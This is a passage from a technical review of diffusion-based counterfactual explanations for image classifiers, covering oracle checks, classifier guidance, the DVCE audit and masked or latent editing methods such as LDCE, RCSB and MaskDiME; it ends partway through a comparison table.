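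Biased training data can also make an oracle less accurate. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), an oracle for coloured digits recognised 99.2% of the digits after training on unbiased data, but 90.7% after training on data in which colour and digit were linked. A correction during training raised this to 96.7%. Here too, the ranking of the generators changed only slightly.

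### When the oracle is right and so is the explanation

A correct explanation can fail the oracle check even when both classifiers work as intended. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) built a set of celebrity photographs with a copyright tag in the corner and correlated the tag's opacity with smiling. A classifier trained on these pictures can learn to rely on the tag instead of the mouth. For such a model, the correct counterfactual changes the tag and leaves the mouth closed. A good smile classifier will still classify the picture as "not smiling". The edit will therefore count as a failure in the oracle score, the oracle target accuracy and the joint success rate, even though it shows the developer what is wrong with the model.

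Bender, Delzer and colleagues use these disagreements to retrain the explained model. They call a counterfactual "true" if it changes the feature that defines the class and "false" if it doesn't. In one of their examples, the model was meant to detect blond hair but had learned to associate it with women. Some edits of blond women produced blond men, whom the model no longer classified as blond. An oracle trained on data without this correlation can find such images automatically. The method then adds them to the training data with their original label, "blond".

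In their audit of classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Väth and colleagues similarly argue that low oracle target accuracy shouldn't count against the generator, whose job is to reveal how the classifier behaves. If changes irrelevant to the class are enough to flip a prediction, the user learns to trust that classifier less.

This argument seems right for the copyright tag but weaker for adversarial noise. Noise shows that the classifier is fragile, but nearly all ordinary networks are fragile in this way, and the developer still doesn't know which visible features the model uses. The 52 disputed images in the table could be of either kind, and the oracle's output doesn't distinguish between them.

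A second oracle trained on different data can help tell these causes apart. An oracle trained on the same tagged photographs would probably also have learned to use the tag, so changing the tag should flip its prediction along with the explained model's. An oracle trained on untagged photographs should stay at "not smiling". If the edit flips the explained model and only the oracle trained on tagged photographs, a shared shortcut is a likely cause, although noise that fools both is also possible. If it flips neither oracle, the edit probably exploits accidents in the explained model's weights. The developer could also add the tag by hand to other photographs and see whether the explained model's prediction changes, much as Jeanneret and colleagues did with high cheekbones.

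### What human judges can add

People can describe what changed in an image, which an oracle cannot do because it outputs only a class. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) checked the trends in their edited tissue images with independent classifiers. They also showed pathologists the transition from each original to its counterfactual and asked which tissue features appeared or disappeared.

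Human experts can also test whether an edited image shows the target. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) asked five ophthalmologists to grade 20 real and 20 edited photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages its blood vessels. Half the edits added signs of the disease to a healthy eye, and half removed them from a diseased one. The doctors' grades matched the intended class for 78% of the edited images and the recorded class for 81% of the real ones.

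The difference is not statistically significant, but the study is small, and its confidence interval allows a true figure for the edited images as low as about 64%. Ilanchezian and colleagues also used only edits that had reached a target probability above 0.5 and that more than five participants in an earlier test had taken for real photographs. The result therefore supports the claim that the method's good images show the disease, but it doesn't measure how often the method produces such images. *DiG-IN* (2023) has the same limitation. Its 30 participants compared edits of everyday photographs made by two methods, and the study left out any pair in which either image had a target score below 0.8.

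Human judgement is too slow for thousands of images, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues call it impractical at that scale. It could be most useful for images where the two classifiers disagree. In the example above, a person would need to look at only 54 of the 100 faces, and could usually tell a faded copyright tag from a picture with no visible change. A few of the 38 joint successes would also be worth checking, in case both models had made the same mistake.

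## Diffusion guidance on ImageNet: an audit of 92,400 images

In an audit of diffusion-based counterfactuals, Väth and colleagues recommended oracle target accuracy, the share of edited images that a second classifier assigns to the target class. They generated 92,400 edited photographs to test how often one method, Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), reaches the target for different classifiers, and which of its parts are responsible. Augustin and colleagues had developed DVCE for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Like most diffusion methods, it depends on classifier guidance.

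### What guidance aims for

At each step, a diffusion model turns the current noisy image x_t into the mean μ and covariance Σ of a normal distribution, and the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from it. In the standard form, which comes from Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), classifier guidance shifts this mean towards the target class:

μ′ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(target | x_t)

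The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the classifier's log-probability for the target rises fastest, and the scale s sets the strength of the push. Ideally, the sampler would draw the next image with a probability proportional to the diffusion model's probability for that image times the classifier's probability that it shows the target. Nobody can sample from that product efficiently, so Dhariwal and Nichol approximate the classifier's log-probability as linear near μ. The product is then a normal distribution again, with its mean shifted by Σ times the gradient.

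Multiplying the gradient by s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. An ideal sampler would therefore return each finished image x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · p(target | x)^s

where p(x) is the diffusion model's own probability for x. High-scoring images become likelier, but low-scoring ones remain possible. Suppose that 99% of the plausible images near an original score 0.1 for the target class and the other 1% score 0.9. The two groups then have total weights of 0.99 · 0.1^s and 0.01 · 0.9^s.

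| Scale s | Weight of the images scoring 0.1 | Weight of the images scoring 0.9 | Share of samples scoring 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0081 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.00099 | 0.00729 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.0000099 | 0.0059 | 99.8% |

No finite scale brings the share to 100%, and the right scale depends on the photograph. If only one plausible image in 10,000 scores 0.9, then s = 3 gives 7% instead of 88%. A fixed weight in a penalised loss has the same weakness, because the most likely image under this formula is the one that minimises −log p(x) − s · log p(target | x). This is a penalised loss with implausibility in place of distance. But a sampler draws at random, so one run may reach the target and the next may miss it.

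Dhariwal and Nichol first tried a guidance scale of s = 1 on ImageNet. The classifier gave the target class a probability of about 50% on the finished images, but the pictures didn't look like that class. With larger scales the probability rose to nearly 100%, and with s = 10 the corgi pictures looked much more like corgis. But recall, which measures how much of the real data's diversity the samples cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

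### Why real samplers fall short of the ideal

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that guidance doesn't sample from the weighted distribution above. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) review the reason in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. A real sampler applies the weighting to noisy images at every step, which differs from weighting the clean images and then adding noise. Their paper is mainly about classifier-free guidance, which replaces the classifier with a diffusion model trained on class labels, but *REPA-G* (2026) makes the same point about classifier guidance.

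The example with two kinds of images shows roughly how large the error is. Early in sampling, a very noisy image could still turn into any of the plausible pictures. Their average score is 0.99 · 0.1 + 0.01 · 0.9 = 0.108, which is what a good classifier for noisy images would output. With s = 3, guidance gives this noisy image a weight of 0.108³, or 0.0013. The ideal sampler would cube the scores before averaging them, which gives 0.0083. Guidance therefore gives less than a sixth of the ideal weight to a noisy image that could still become one of the rare high-scoring pictures.

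Raising s further is not a safe remedy. Chidambaram and colleagues also proved that if the diffusion model has any error, a large enough s pushes the samples outside the range of real data.

Counterfactuals add another difficulty because most of the models they explain were trained only on clean images, whereas Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy ones. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that a face classifier's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing before the images had gone through a quarter of the noising steps.

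DVCE therefore applies the explained model to an estimate of the clean image. The diffusion model predicts the noise ε̂ in x_t, and solving the noising equation for the clean image gives

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

An error in the predicted noise is multiplied by √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) in the estimate of the finished image. This factor is 3 when ᾱ_t is 0.1 and one third when ᾱ_t is 0.9, so the estimate is poor early in the process and good near the end. *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (2023) also describes the estimate as usually inconsistent with the finished image, especially in the early steps.

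Even a perfect noise prediction wouldn't remove the problem, because x̂₀ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t. If a noisy face could turn out to have either a closed mouth or a broad smile, x̂₀ shows a blurred mouth in between. The classifier scores this blurred image, but guidance needs the average of the classifier's scores for the possible clean images.

The gradients can be misleading too. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, used an ordinary classifier and clean-image estimates to steer a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". In a failed run, the classifier's loss still fell to a low level. They attribute this to adversarial gradients, which lower the loss without producing the target's features. Training the classifier on noisy images reduces the problem because noise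 smooths its response to small changes. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had already pointed out that classifier guidance can be interpreted as an adversarial attack on the classifier.

### How DVCE edits a photograph

DVCE adds noise to the photograph up to step 100 of 200, halfway through the noising process, and then denoises it. This keeps the rough layout but leaves room to change finer details. Augustin and colleagues also tried starting a quarter and three quarters of the way through. When they turned a Siamese cat into an Egyptian cat, the target score was 0.76 from a quarter and 0.99 from both halfway and three quarters. With a jellyfish and the target "sea anemone", all three starting points gave at least 0.97. The researchers chose halfway as the best compromise between closeness to the original, realism and visible features of the target.

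At each step, DVCE computes two gradients on the clean-image estimate, g_c for the target's log-probability and g_d for the pixel distance from the original. It scales both to length 1 before combining them:

g = 0.1 · g_c/‖g_c‖ − 0.15 · g_d/‖g_d‖

The sampler then shifts the mean μ by Σ‖μ‖g. Only the direction of each gradient affects this shift, so the edit doesn't stall when the classifier is very sure of the original class and its gradient is tiny, as happened with the squared error in the penalised search. The same two weights worked across images and classifiers, unlike the weights of the older method that produced the failed keeshond edits. But DVCE has no rule that raises the weight when the score is too low, so its images can still miss the target prediction.

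The last component deals with adversarial gradients. With an ordinary classifier, Augustin and colleagues got hardly any visible changes, even when they used clean-image estimates. They therefore added a robust classifier, whose gradients follow visible features, and limited how far it could pull the edit away from the explained model.

Let v be the explained model's gradient and w the helper's, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE uses w. If it is larger, DVCE moves w to the edge of a cone with an angle of 30° around v. The new direction is

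u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w⊥ ≈ 0.87v + 0.5w⊥

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, again scaled to length 1. Since u is less than 90° from v, a small enough step along u always raises the explained model's score. Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1° to 50°. At 15° or less, the pictures often had no features of the target class, while at 30° or more they all did. They settled on 30° to stay close to the explained model's own gradient.

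The projection can improve the score as well as the picture. For a ringlet butterfly with the target "monarch", an ordinary Swin Transformer's score was only 0.47 when guided by its own gradient, but 0.98 with the projection.

Augustin and colleagues report validity as the average target score, which was 0.932 for a robust classifier. This average limits how many images could have missed the target, though it isn't a flip rate. If more than about 14% of the images had scored below 0.5, the average would have been under 0.932 even if all the others had scored 1. In their user study, 20 participants rated edits made with the same classifier and settings. On average, they found meaningful features of the target class in 62% of DVCE's pictures, compared with 48% and 39% for two older methods. DVCE's 62% is still well below what the target scores might suggest.

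### What the audit found

Väth and colleagues took 50 validation photographs from each of six classes: cheetah, Chesapeake Bay retriever, mashed potato, coral reef, alp and burrito. They edited each photograph towards eleven targets, including leopard, carbonara, volcano and pizza. They repeated these 3,300 edits for each combination of seven classifiers and four variants of DVCE (with and without the clean-image estimate, and with and without the cone projection). The run took about two days on four graphics cards.

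The main results draw on far fewer than 92,400 images. For each original class, Augustin and colleagues had identified one closely related target, such as leopard for cheetah, and these results cover only those six pairs, with 300 images per classifier. "Alp" and "burrito" are on both the original and target lists, so in 2 of the 66 combinations the target is the class that the photograph already shows.

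The next table gives the full method's results for the six related pairs. Target accuracy is the flip rate under the strict reading, which counts an image only if the explained model assigns it to the target class. The last column gives the lowest and highest oracle target accuracy among four or five other trained classifiers.

| Explained model | Accuracy on real photographs | Target accuracy | Oracle target accuracy |
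|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 0.84 | 0.66–0.76 |
| AlexNet, an early image network | 63.3% | 0.99 | 0.32–0.43 |
| U-Net trained on noisy images | not reported | 0.99 | 0.36–0.57 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.8% | 0.95 | 0.28–0.54 |
| Swin Transformer | 87.3% | 0.90 | 0.30–0.64 |
| SimCLR | 74.2% | 0.45 | 0.07–0.20 |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 0.00 | 0.14–0.23 |

DVCE usually reached the target for the four trained networks other than SimCLR and the robust model, but the oracles mostly disagreed with those networks. AlexNet assigned 99% of its edited images to the target class, while ConvNeXt assigned only 38% of the same images to it. So for at least 61% of the images, AlexNet predicted the target and ConvNeXt did not, which is far more than ConvNeXt's mistakes could explain. The robust model is a less reliable oracle. It assigned the smallest share of images to the target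 for each of these four networks, but it correctly classifies only 58% of real photographs, so it would probably misclassify many flawless edits.

The robust model showed the reverse pattern. It had more misses than these four networks, but the oracles usually found the target in its images. Its edits were also larger, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.38, compared with 0.29 to 0.32 for the others. This fits the idea that an ordinary network's prediction can flip before the picture visibly changes, while a robust network's prediction flips only after it does.

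SimCLR learned its features without labels, and Väth and colleagues suspect that such features are poorly suited to this kind of guidance. None of its edited images stayed in the original class, so the 55% that missed the target must have ended up in some third class. Under the loosest definition of validity, which requires only a change of class, DVCE would have succeeded every time.

SimCLR agreed with the oracles even less than the table suggests. It gave the same class as a given oracle, whether the target or any other, for only 1% to 6% of the images, and the share that both models assigned to the target can't be higher than that. This is very low agreement for a network with 74% accuracy, and a fault in how the images were passed to SimCLR could produce a similar result. The 0.45 figure is therefore weak evidence about networks trained without labels. It also varied widely between the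 six original classes, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

### Removing components and changing targets

Väth and colleagues report the other conditions as changes from the full method. Adding these to the original figures gives the following target accuracies:

| Explained model | Full method | No cone projection | No clean-image estimate | Ten other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
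| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| U-Net | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Random AlexNet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The clean-image estimate matters most for reaching the target. Without it, images generated for ConvNeXt and the Swin Transformer missed the target almost two thirds of the time, and those for SimCLR always missed. The U-Net didn't need the estimate because it was trained on noisy images. AlexNet hardly needed it either, which Väth and colleagues suggest is because such a simple network relies on a few features that survive the noise.

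Removing the cone projection lowered oracle target accuracy much more than target accuracy. AlexNet's target accuracy fell by one percentage point, while its oracle target accuracy fell from 0.32–0.43 to 0.03–0.10. ConvNeXt's oracle target accuracy fell to 0.01–0.20. It would have been almost impossible to tell from the flip rate alone that the images had become adversarial examples. Oracle target accuracy stayed somewhat higher for the U-Net, at 0.05–0.30, which is consistent with Shen and colleagues' argument that training on noise makes gradients less adversarial.

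Only SimCLR did better without the projection. Väth and colleagues think its gradients differed so much from the helper model's that the compromise direction worked for neither model.

The last column covers the ten targets that Augustin and colleagues did not choose as the closest match. Target accuracy fell for every trained model except SimCLR, with a drop of 35 points for the Swin Transformer. Oracle target accuracy fell for all the trained models. The idealised sampler suggests that this happens because far fewer plausible images near a photograph of a cheetah look like a pizza than like a leopard, so guidance of the same strength finds the pizza images less often. Some targets may also be unreachable, because a half-noised photograph keeps much of its original layout.

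These averages probably understate the difficulty of distant targets, because the ten others include fairly close ones, such as tiger for cheetah, and the two cases in which the target was the original class. Augustin and colleagues had already listed dissimilar targets among their method's failures. Väth and colleagues doubt that counterfactuals for such targets are useful at all, though they add that nobody has a good rule for choosing targets.

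### Edits for a network that has learned nothing

Väth and colleagues included the network with random weights as a control. They expected no meaningful changes in the pictures because its gradients contain no information about classes such as leopard or pizza. The network itself never assigned an image to the target class, but the five oracles did so for 14% to 23% of its images.

The helper, a robust classifier, was responsible for the oracles' figures, which fell to between 0% and 4% when Väth and colleagues removed the cone projection. With the projection, half a unit of every step follows the helper's direction, however meaningless the rest of the step is. These half-units can also add up. If the helper's direction stayed the same for 100 steps while the explained model's direction was random each time, the helper's contributions would total 100 × 0.5 = 50 units, and the random ones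 would mostly cancel out, leaving about √100 × 0.87, or 9 units.

SimCLR is a second example, which the paper doesn't discuss. Without the clean-image estimate, its target accuracy was zero and the oracles assigned 14% to 24% of its images to the target. These figures and its average LPIPS distance of 0.26 almost match the random network's, so on noisy images the trained SimCLR network contributed no more to the edit than an untrained one.

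This is a serious problem because a developer would take the visible changes as evidence about the explained model. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured how often the helper intervenes. Over 100 images and 100 steps, the angle between the two gradients exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases, so the projection was almost always active. The paper concludes that one can't attribute the changes to the explained model alone.

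Augustin and colleagues tried three different robust classifiers as helpers and found that the pictures changed no more than they did between random seeds. The result doesn't depend much on which helper one uses, but all three had similar robust training and may rely on the same features. The test therefore can't separate what the explained model responds to from what robust classifiers have in common. Running the same edit with a random network, as Väth and colleagues did, is a better control. If similar leopard spots appear there too, they are weak evidence of what ConvNeXt responds to.

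A better solution would be to make the explained model's own gradients usable. The same group tried this in *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024), using artificial images of sports balls. Guidance by an ordinary classifier reached the target class in 16% of samples. Using estimates of the clean image raised this to 39%, and also smoothing the gradients over successive steps raised it to 86%. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 97%. Smoothing alone had no effect, so it helps only when the gradients are already informative.

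In the 2025 follow-up, Vaeth and colleagues reached 91% on sports balls and over 99% on high-resolution faces with a simpler moving average. The target for the faces was "female", a label that 64% of the training faces already had, which makes the second figure less remarkable. Both papers generate pictures from pure noise instead of editing photographs, and neither checks the results with a second classifier. It is not yet known whether smoothing could replace the helper on ImageNet.

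*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* builds the classifier into the diffusion model, so it doesn't need a separate classifier trained on noisy images. This approach suits new systems better than it suits classifiers already in use.

### Rejecting the misses

Väth and colleagues propose dealing with the random network by discarding every image that the explained model doesn't assign to the target class. In their audit, this would have removed all 300 of the random network's images, 55% of SimCLR's, 16% of the robust model's and 1% of AlexNet's.

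Rejecting images until one passes restores the hard condition that guidance relaxes, so every image the sampler returns is valid and the strength of guidance affects only how long sampling takes. In the first example, where 1% of plausible images score 0.9, an ideal sampler with a threshold of 0.5 would need 100 tries on average without guidance, 12 with s = 1, and just over one with s = 3. If only one plausible image in 10,000 scored 0.9, it would need about 15 tries even with s = 3. Like Wachter's rule, the procedure needs a limit in case the target is unreachable.

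The rejection step guarantees only validity. Nearly all of AlexNet's images would pass, although ConvNeXt assigned fewer than four in ten of them to the target class. An image can also pass while showing features that come from the helper, since the explained model may have changed its prediction because of another change in the image. The random network was an easy case because it never predicted the target class. For a trained model, rejection doesn't separate the helper's influence from that of the explained model.

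Rejection also makes the flip rate meaningless unless researchers compute it beforehand, because afterwards it is 100% for every method. A fair report would therefore also include the number of photographs left without a valid image. Bender, Kunz and colleagues count photographs instead of attempts. For each photograph, they keep only the attempt with the highest target score, so that many successes on one easy photograph can't hide failures on others.

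An empty result is still useful to a developer with a single photograph because it clearly shows that the method failed. Without the rejection step, DVCE would have returned a realistic picture, possibly with a few leopard spots unrelated to the explained model.

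## Latent diffusion and edits confined to one region

Later methods don't use DVCE's helper classifier and restrict the edit in other ways. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (LDCE) discards the parts of the explained model's gradient that the generator doesn't support. Other methods let the gradient change only one region of the image. Both restrictions rule out some edits that would produce the target prediction, so one would expect more counterfactuals to miss it.

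### Filtering the gradient

LDCE edits the photograph's latent code, or latent, which here is a small, compressed grid of numbers. The diffusion model works only on the latent and leaves fine texture to the decoder. LDCE first adds noise to the original's latent, then repeats these steps until the noise is gone:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise twice, once with the target class as an input (ε_c) and once without it (ε_u).
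2. LDCE uses ε_u to estimate the clean latent, decodes the estimate into a picture and runs the explained model on it.
3. It computes the gradient of the explained model's loss with respect to the noisy latent.
4. At each position in the grid, it measures the angle between this gradient and ε_c − ε_u. If the angle is above a threshold, it sets the gradient there to zero.
5. It rescales what is left to length 1, adds a rescaled distance gradient and takes a denoising step.

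Step 4 is the filter, which *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* calls consensus guidance. It relies on Bayes' rule, by which

∇ log p(target | z) = ∇ log p(z | target) − ∇ log p(z)

where z is the noisy latent. A diffusion model that can generate with and without a class therefore contains an implicit classifier, and ε_c − ε_u gives its gradient, up to sign and scale. The researchers set the threshold by hand, at 45° to 55° depending on the dataset.

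LDCE was tested on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the explained model and each target chosen at random from the four most closely related classes. The flip rate was 98.4% without the filter. Adding the filter lowered it to 83.1% for a diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes and 84.4% for one that takes text prompts. These rates are for finished images, because the explained model classifies the image that LDCE decodes from the last latent.

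The filter therefore raised the share of misses from 1.6% to about 16%. One reason is that the filtered step is as long as the unfiltered one but points less directly towards a higher score. If the positions the filter keeps hold a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the score initially rises half as fast.

But the filter lowered FID from 21.7 to 14.0 with the class-based generator. With the text-based one, FID was 21.0, hardly better than without the filter. Some of the lost flips may have been adversarial examples, in which case losing them is an improvement. The flip rate can't show whether they were, and the paper reports no oracle score for these images.

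### Does the filter let the generator decide?

The paper argues that the filter, unlike DVCE's helper, doesn't confound the explanation. LDCE replaces rejected gradients with zeros instead of the generator's own direction, so only the explained model's gradients move the image towards the target.

But choosing which gradients to keep also influences the edit. The text-based generator has four numbers at each grid position, and its threshold on ImageNet is 50°. Two unrelated directions in four dimensions lie within 50° of each other about 12% of the time. LDCE would therefore keep roughly an eighth of the gradient even from a network with random weights, and all of it would point partly in the direction the generator associates with the target. LDCE would then rescale what remained to full strength. The random-network control that Väth and colleagues ran on DVCE would be just as useful for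 LDCE.

The filter could also block a correct explanation. If a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag, its gradient is large at the tag, but a generator that learned about smiles from other pictures is unlikely to match the classifier there. With a generator trained on the same tagged photographs, the filter might allow the change.

Some of LDCE's explanations hold for real photographs. Its edits suggested that ResNet-50 misclassifies young bald eagles because they don't yet have white heads. The researchers collected 50 photographs of young eagles, and the network misclassified 88% of them. Similar tests gave error rates of 74% for painted wooden spoons, which the network mistook for maracas, and 48% for closed-toe sandals, which it mistook for running shoes. These tests are stronger evidence than a flipped prediction on an edited image, because no generator made the pictures.

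### COUT: how early the prediction changes

The class-based version of LDCE flipped 88% of images between zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse), 100% between cheetah and cougar, and 99% between Egyptian and Persian cat. The text-based version flipped 81%, 98% and 99%, respectively. The paper also reports COUT (counterfactual transition), a measure by Khorram and Fuxin that tracks how the scores change on the way from the original to the counterfactual.

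To compute it, one ranks the pixels by how much the edit changed them and copies them into the original in batches, starting with the largest changes. This gives a series of images x⁽⁰⁾, …, x⁽ᵀ⁾ that runs from the original to the counterfactual. The explained model scores each one for the source class and the target class. With f_k for the score of class k, the area under its curve is

A_k = (1/T) Σ ½ [f_k(x⁽ᵗ⁾) + f_k(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

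and COUT = A_target − A_source, which lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose two edits both turn a zebra into a sorrel with a final score of 0.90. In this invented example, the pixels go in over four batches:

| Share of pixels copied | Edit A: sorrel | Edit A: zebra | Edit B: sorrel | Edit B: zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
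| 75% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| **Area** | **0.73** | **0.21** | **0.23** | **0.67** |

Each edit counts as one success in the flip rate, but COUT is 0.52 for A and −0.44 for B. In A, applying the edit to only the quarter of the pixels that changed most is enough to flip the prediction, so a developer knows where to look. In B, the model keeps predicting "zebra" until nearly all the changes are in place, including the faintest.

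An average COUT is harder to interpret because misses lower it too. On zebra and sorrel, the text-based LDCE has a COUT of −0.21. If the 19% of images that missed each kept probabilities near 0.05 for the target and 0.90 for the source, they would contribute about −0.16 to that average. The successful edits would then average about −0.06, which is closer to neutral. Reporting COUT separately for valid images would remove the effect of misses.

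### Inpainting inside a mask

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, object to edits that spread over the whole image. In their opening example, an earlier method changes the prediction from jay to bulbul by altering the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Nobody can tell which of these edits changed the prediction.

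Their method, RCSB, allows changes only inside a mask R, which is 1 where the edit may act and 0 elsewhere. Ideally, it would sample a realistic image x that satisfies two conditions:

argmax f(x) = target and (1 − R) ⊙ x = (1 − R) ⊙ x_original

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second condition is hard, and RCSB enforces it. The first is hard only on paper, since RCSB pursues it through classifier guidance and can still miss. Unlike LDCE and DVCE, it has no distance penalty pulling against the target.

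This makes the edit an inpainting task, in which a generator fills a hole in a picture. RCSB uses a generator trained to turn pictures with noise in the hole directly into complete ones. The surroundings stay intact throughout, so the explained model gets more usable information than it would from a picture covered in noise. Sobieski and colleagues improved the guidance in four stages, measuring FID on about 2,000 zebra and sorrel images. Plain guidance gave 46.4. Scoring an estimate of the clean image lowered this to 27.5, smoothing the gradients over successive steps to 23.1, and dividing all the gradients by the length of the first one to 20.2. Starting from a partly noised version of the original region instead of pure noise lowered it to 16.1.

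By default, RCSB chooses the region using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the original prediction. Taking the top 5% of pixels produces scattered dots, so RCSB divides the picture into square cells, adds up the absolute contributions in each, and keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the picture. For a photograph of a squirrel, this selects the head. Users can also paint a region by hand or have a segmentation model find an object from its name.

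RCSB works on pixels, so no decoder comes between the last step and the score.

### How much room the edit needs

The main comparison in the paper hides part of the effect of region size, because the smallest region also gets guidance twice as strong. A second set of runs on zebra and sorrel allows a fairer comparison, with everything fixed except the two settings shown:

| Region, share of picture | Guidance scale | Flip rate | FID |
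|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 94.3% | 10.8 |
| 10% | 4 | 96.7% | 12.3 |
| 15% | 2 | 97.7% | 11.2 |
| 15% | 3 | 99.5% | 13.5 |
| 15% | 4 | 99.6% | 15.3 |

At a guidance scale of 3, enlarging the region from 10% to 15% of the image cut the misses from 5.7% to 0.5%. Stronger guidance also helped, but it was a worse trade-off than enlarging the region, since the larger region at scale 2 had a better flip rate and FID than the smaller one at scale 4.

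The region's position mattered less than one might expect. Sobieski and colleagues used randomly shaped masks, placed without regard to the classifier, and still flipped its prediction for 87.6% of the zebra and sorrel images when the masks covered 10–20% of the picture, and for 92.2% when they covered 20–30%. For the other two pairs, the rates were about 97% with the smaller masks and over 99% with the larger ones.

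In another test, Sobieski and colleagues ignored the pixels that mattered most to the original prediction when choosing the 10% region to edit. Even with the top 60% of pixels ignored, RCSB flipped 77.7% of the zebra and sorrel images, compared with 94.7% for the default region. A successful edit therefore shows that changing this region is enough to reach the target, given the rest of the picture, but not that the model based its original prediction on that region. They make a related point about the bird, whose new red eye may change the prediction only in combination with feathers that were already there.

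Robust classifiers may need a larger edit region. With the 10% region and unchanged settings, RCSB flipped the prediction for only 36.2% of images on one robust ResNet-50, compared with 94.7% on the ordinary one. Sobieski and colleagues think tuning would easily fix this. But the robust network in the DVCE audit also needed larger edits than the others, and such edits may not fit in a tenth of a zebra photograph. Two other robust networks reached 83.6% and 94.0%, so robustness alone can't explain the low rate.

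### Masks in a compressed space

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, combine both ideas by editing only the masked part of a latent. To make the mask, they compute a heatmap of the regions that support the original class and keep the part above a threshold. They then repeatedly generate an image, compute the explained model's loss on it, and use the gradient to update that part of the latent.

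On 100 images, raising the heatmap threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which shrinks the region, lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95% and raised COUT from 0.79 to 0.84. Chance could account for some of the five-image drop, but the loss curves support a real effect. With the larger region, every image reached the target after about 40 of the 100 updates, whereas with the smaller one the average image reached it only in the last few. Some of the five misses may have needed more updates.

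Luu and colleagues also prove that the masked gradient is less than 90° from the full one, provided some of the gradient lies inside the mask. A small enough step therefore still helps, as with DVCE's cone, but the masked region may be too small to contain a solution.

Luu and colleagues' finished images come from the decoder, as in LDCE. Decoding slightly changes the whole picture, so holding part of a latent fixed doesn't keep the corresponding pixels unchanged. RCSB doesn't have this problem. Luu and colleagues reduce the changes by adjusting the decoder for each photograph, over 500 steps, before the edit. Small differences remain in the background and could in principle contribute to a flip in the prediction.

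### A mask that moves

A fixed mask can fit poorly when the edit changes a shape, as adding a smile does. Guo and colleagues' MaskDiME chooses a new mask at every denoising step. It lets the guided sampler change the 5% or 10% of pixels where the explained model's gradient is largest, and resets the rest to a noisy copy of the original. A second, smaller mask controls which pixels of the clean-image estimate may change before the estimate goes back into the explained model.

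MaskDiME flipped the prediction for every image in the standard face dataset, for both smiles and age, and in two datasets of driving scenes. On high-resolution faces, the rates were 99.4% for smiles and 99.6% for age. All these rates include retries with other weights. MaskDiME also works on pixels and needs no decoding.

Guo and colleagues tested the guidance strength and the mask separately on the smile task:

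| Version | Flip rate | FID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak guidance, no mask | 55.2% | 95.8 | −0.16 |
| Guidance 8 times as strong, no mask | 100% | 15.9 | 0.96 |
| Strong guidance, fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.2 | 0.70 |
| Strong guidance, moving masks | 100% | 0.7 | 0.87 |

The guidance produced the flips, and the mask restored most of the lost realism while barely reducing validity. The masked versions have a better FID partly because many of their pixels are unchanged, but Guo and colleagues also found visible artefacts in the unmasked pictures. Those unmasked pictures have the highest COUT in the table, so a high COUT is not evidence that an edit looks real. Any concentrated change that moves the classifier's score early raises COUT, even if the change looks unnatural.

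### Comparing flip rates between papers

The three animal pairs have become a common test. The next table collects the flip rates, along with COUT for the hardest pair.

| Method | Zebra–sorrel | Cheetah–cougar | Egyptian–Persian cat | COUT, zebra–sorrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0% | 0% | 0% | −0.31 |
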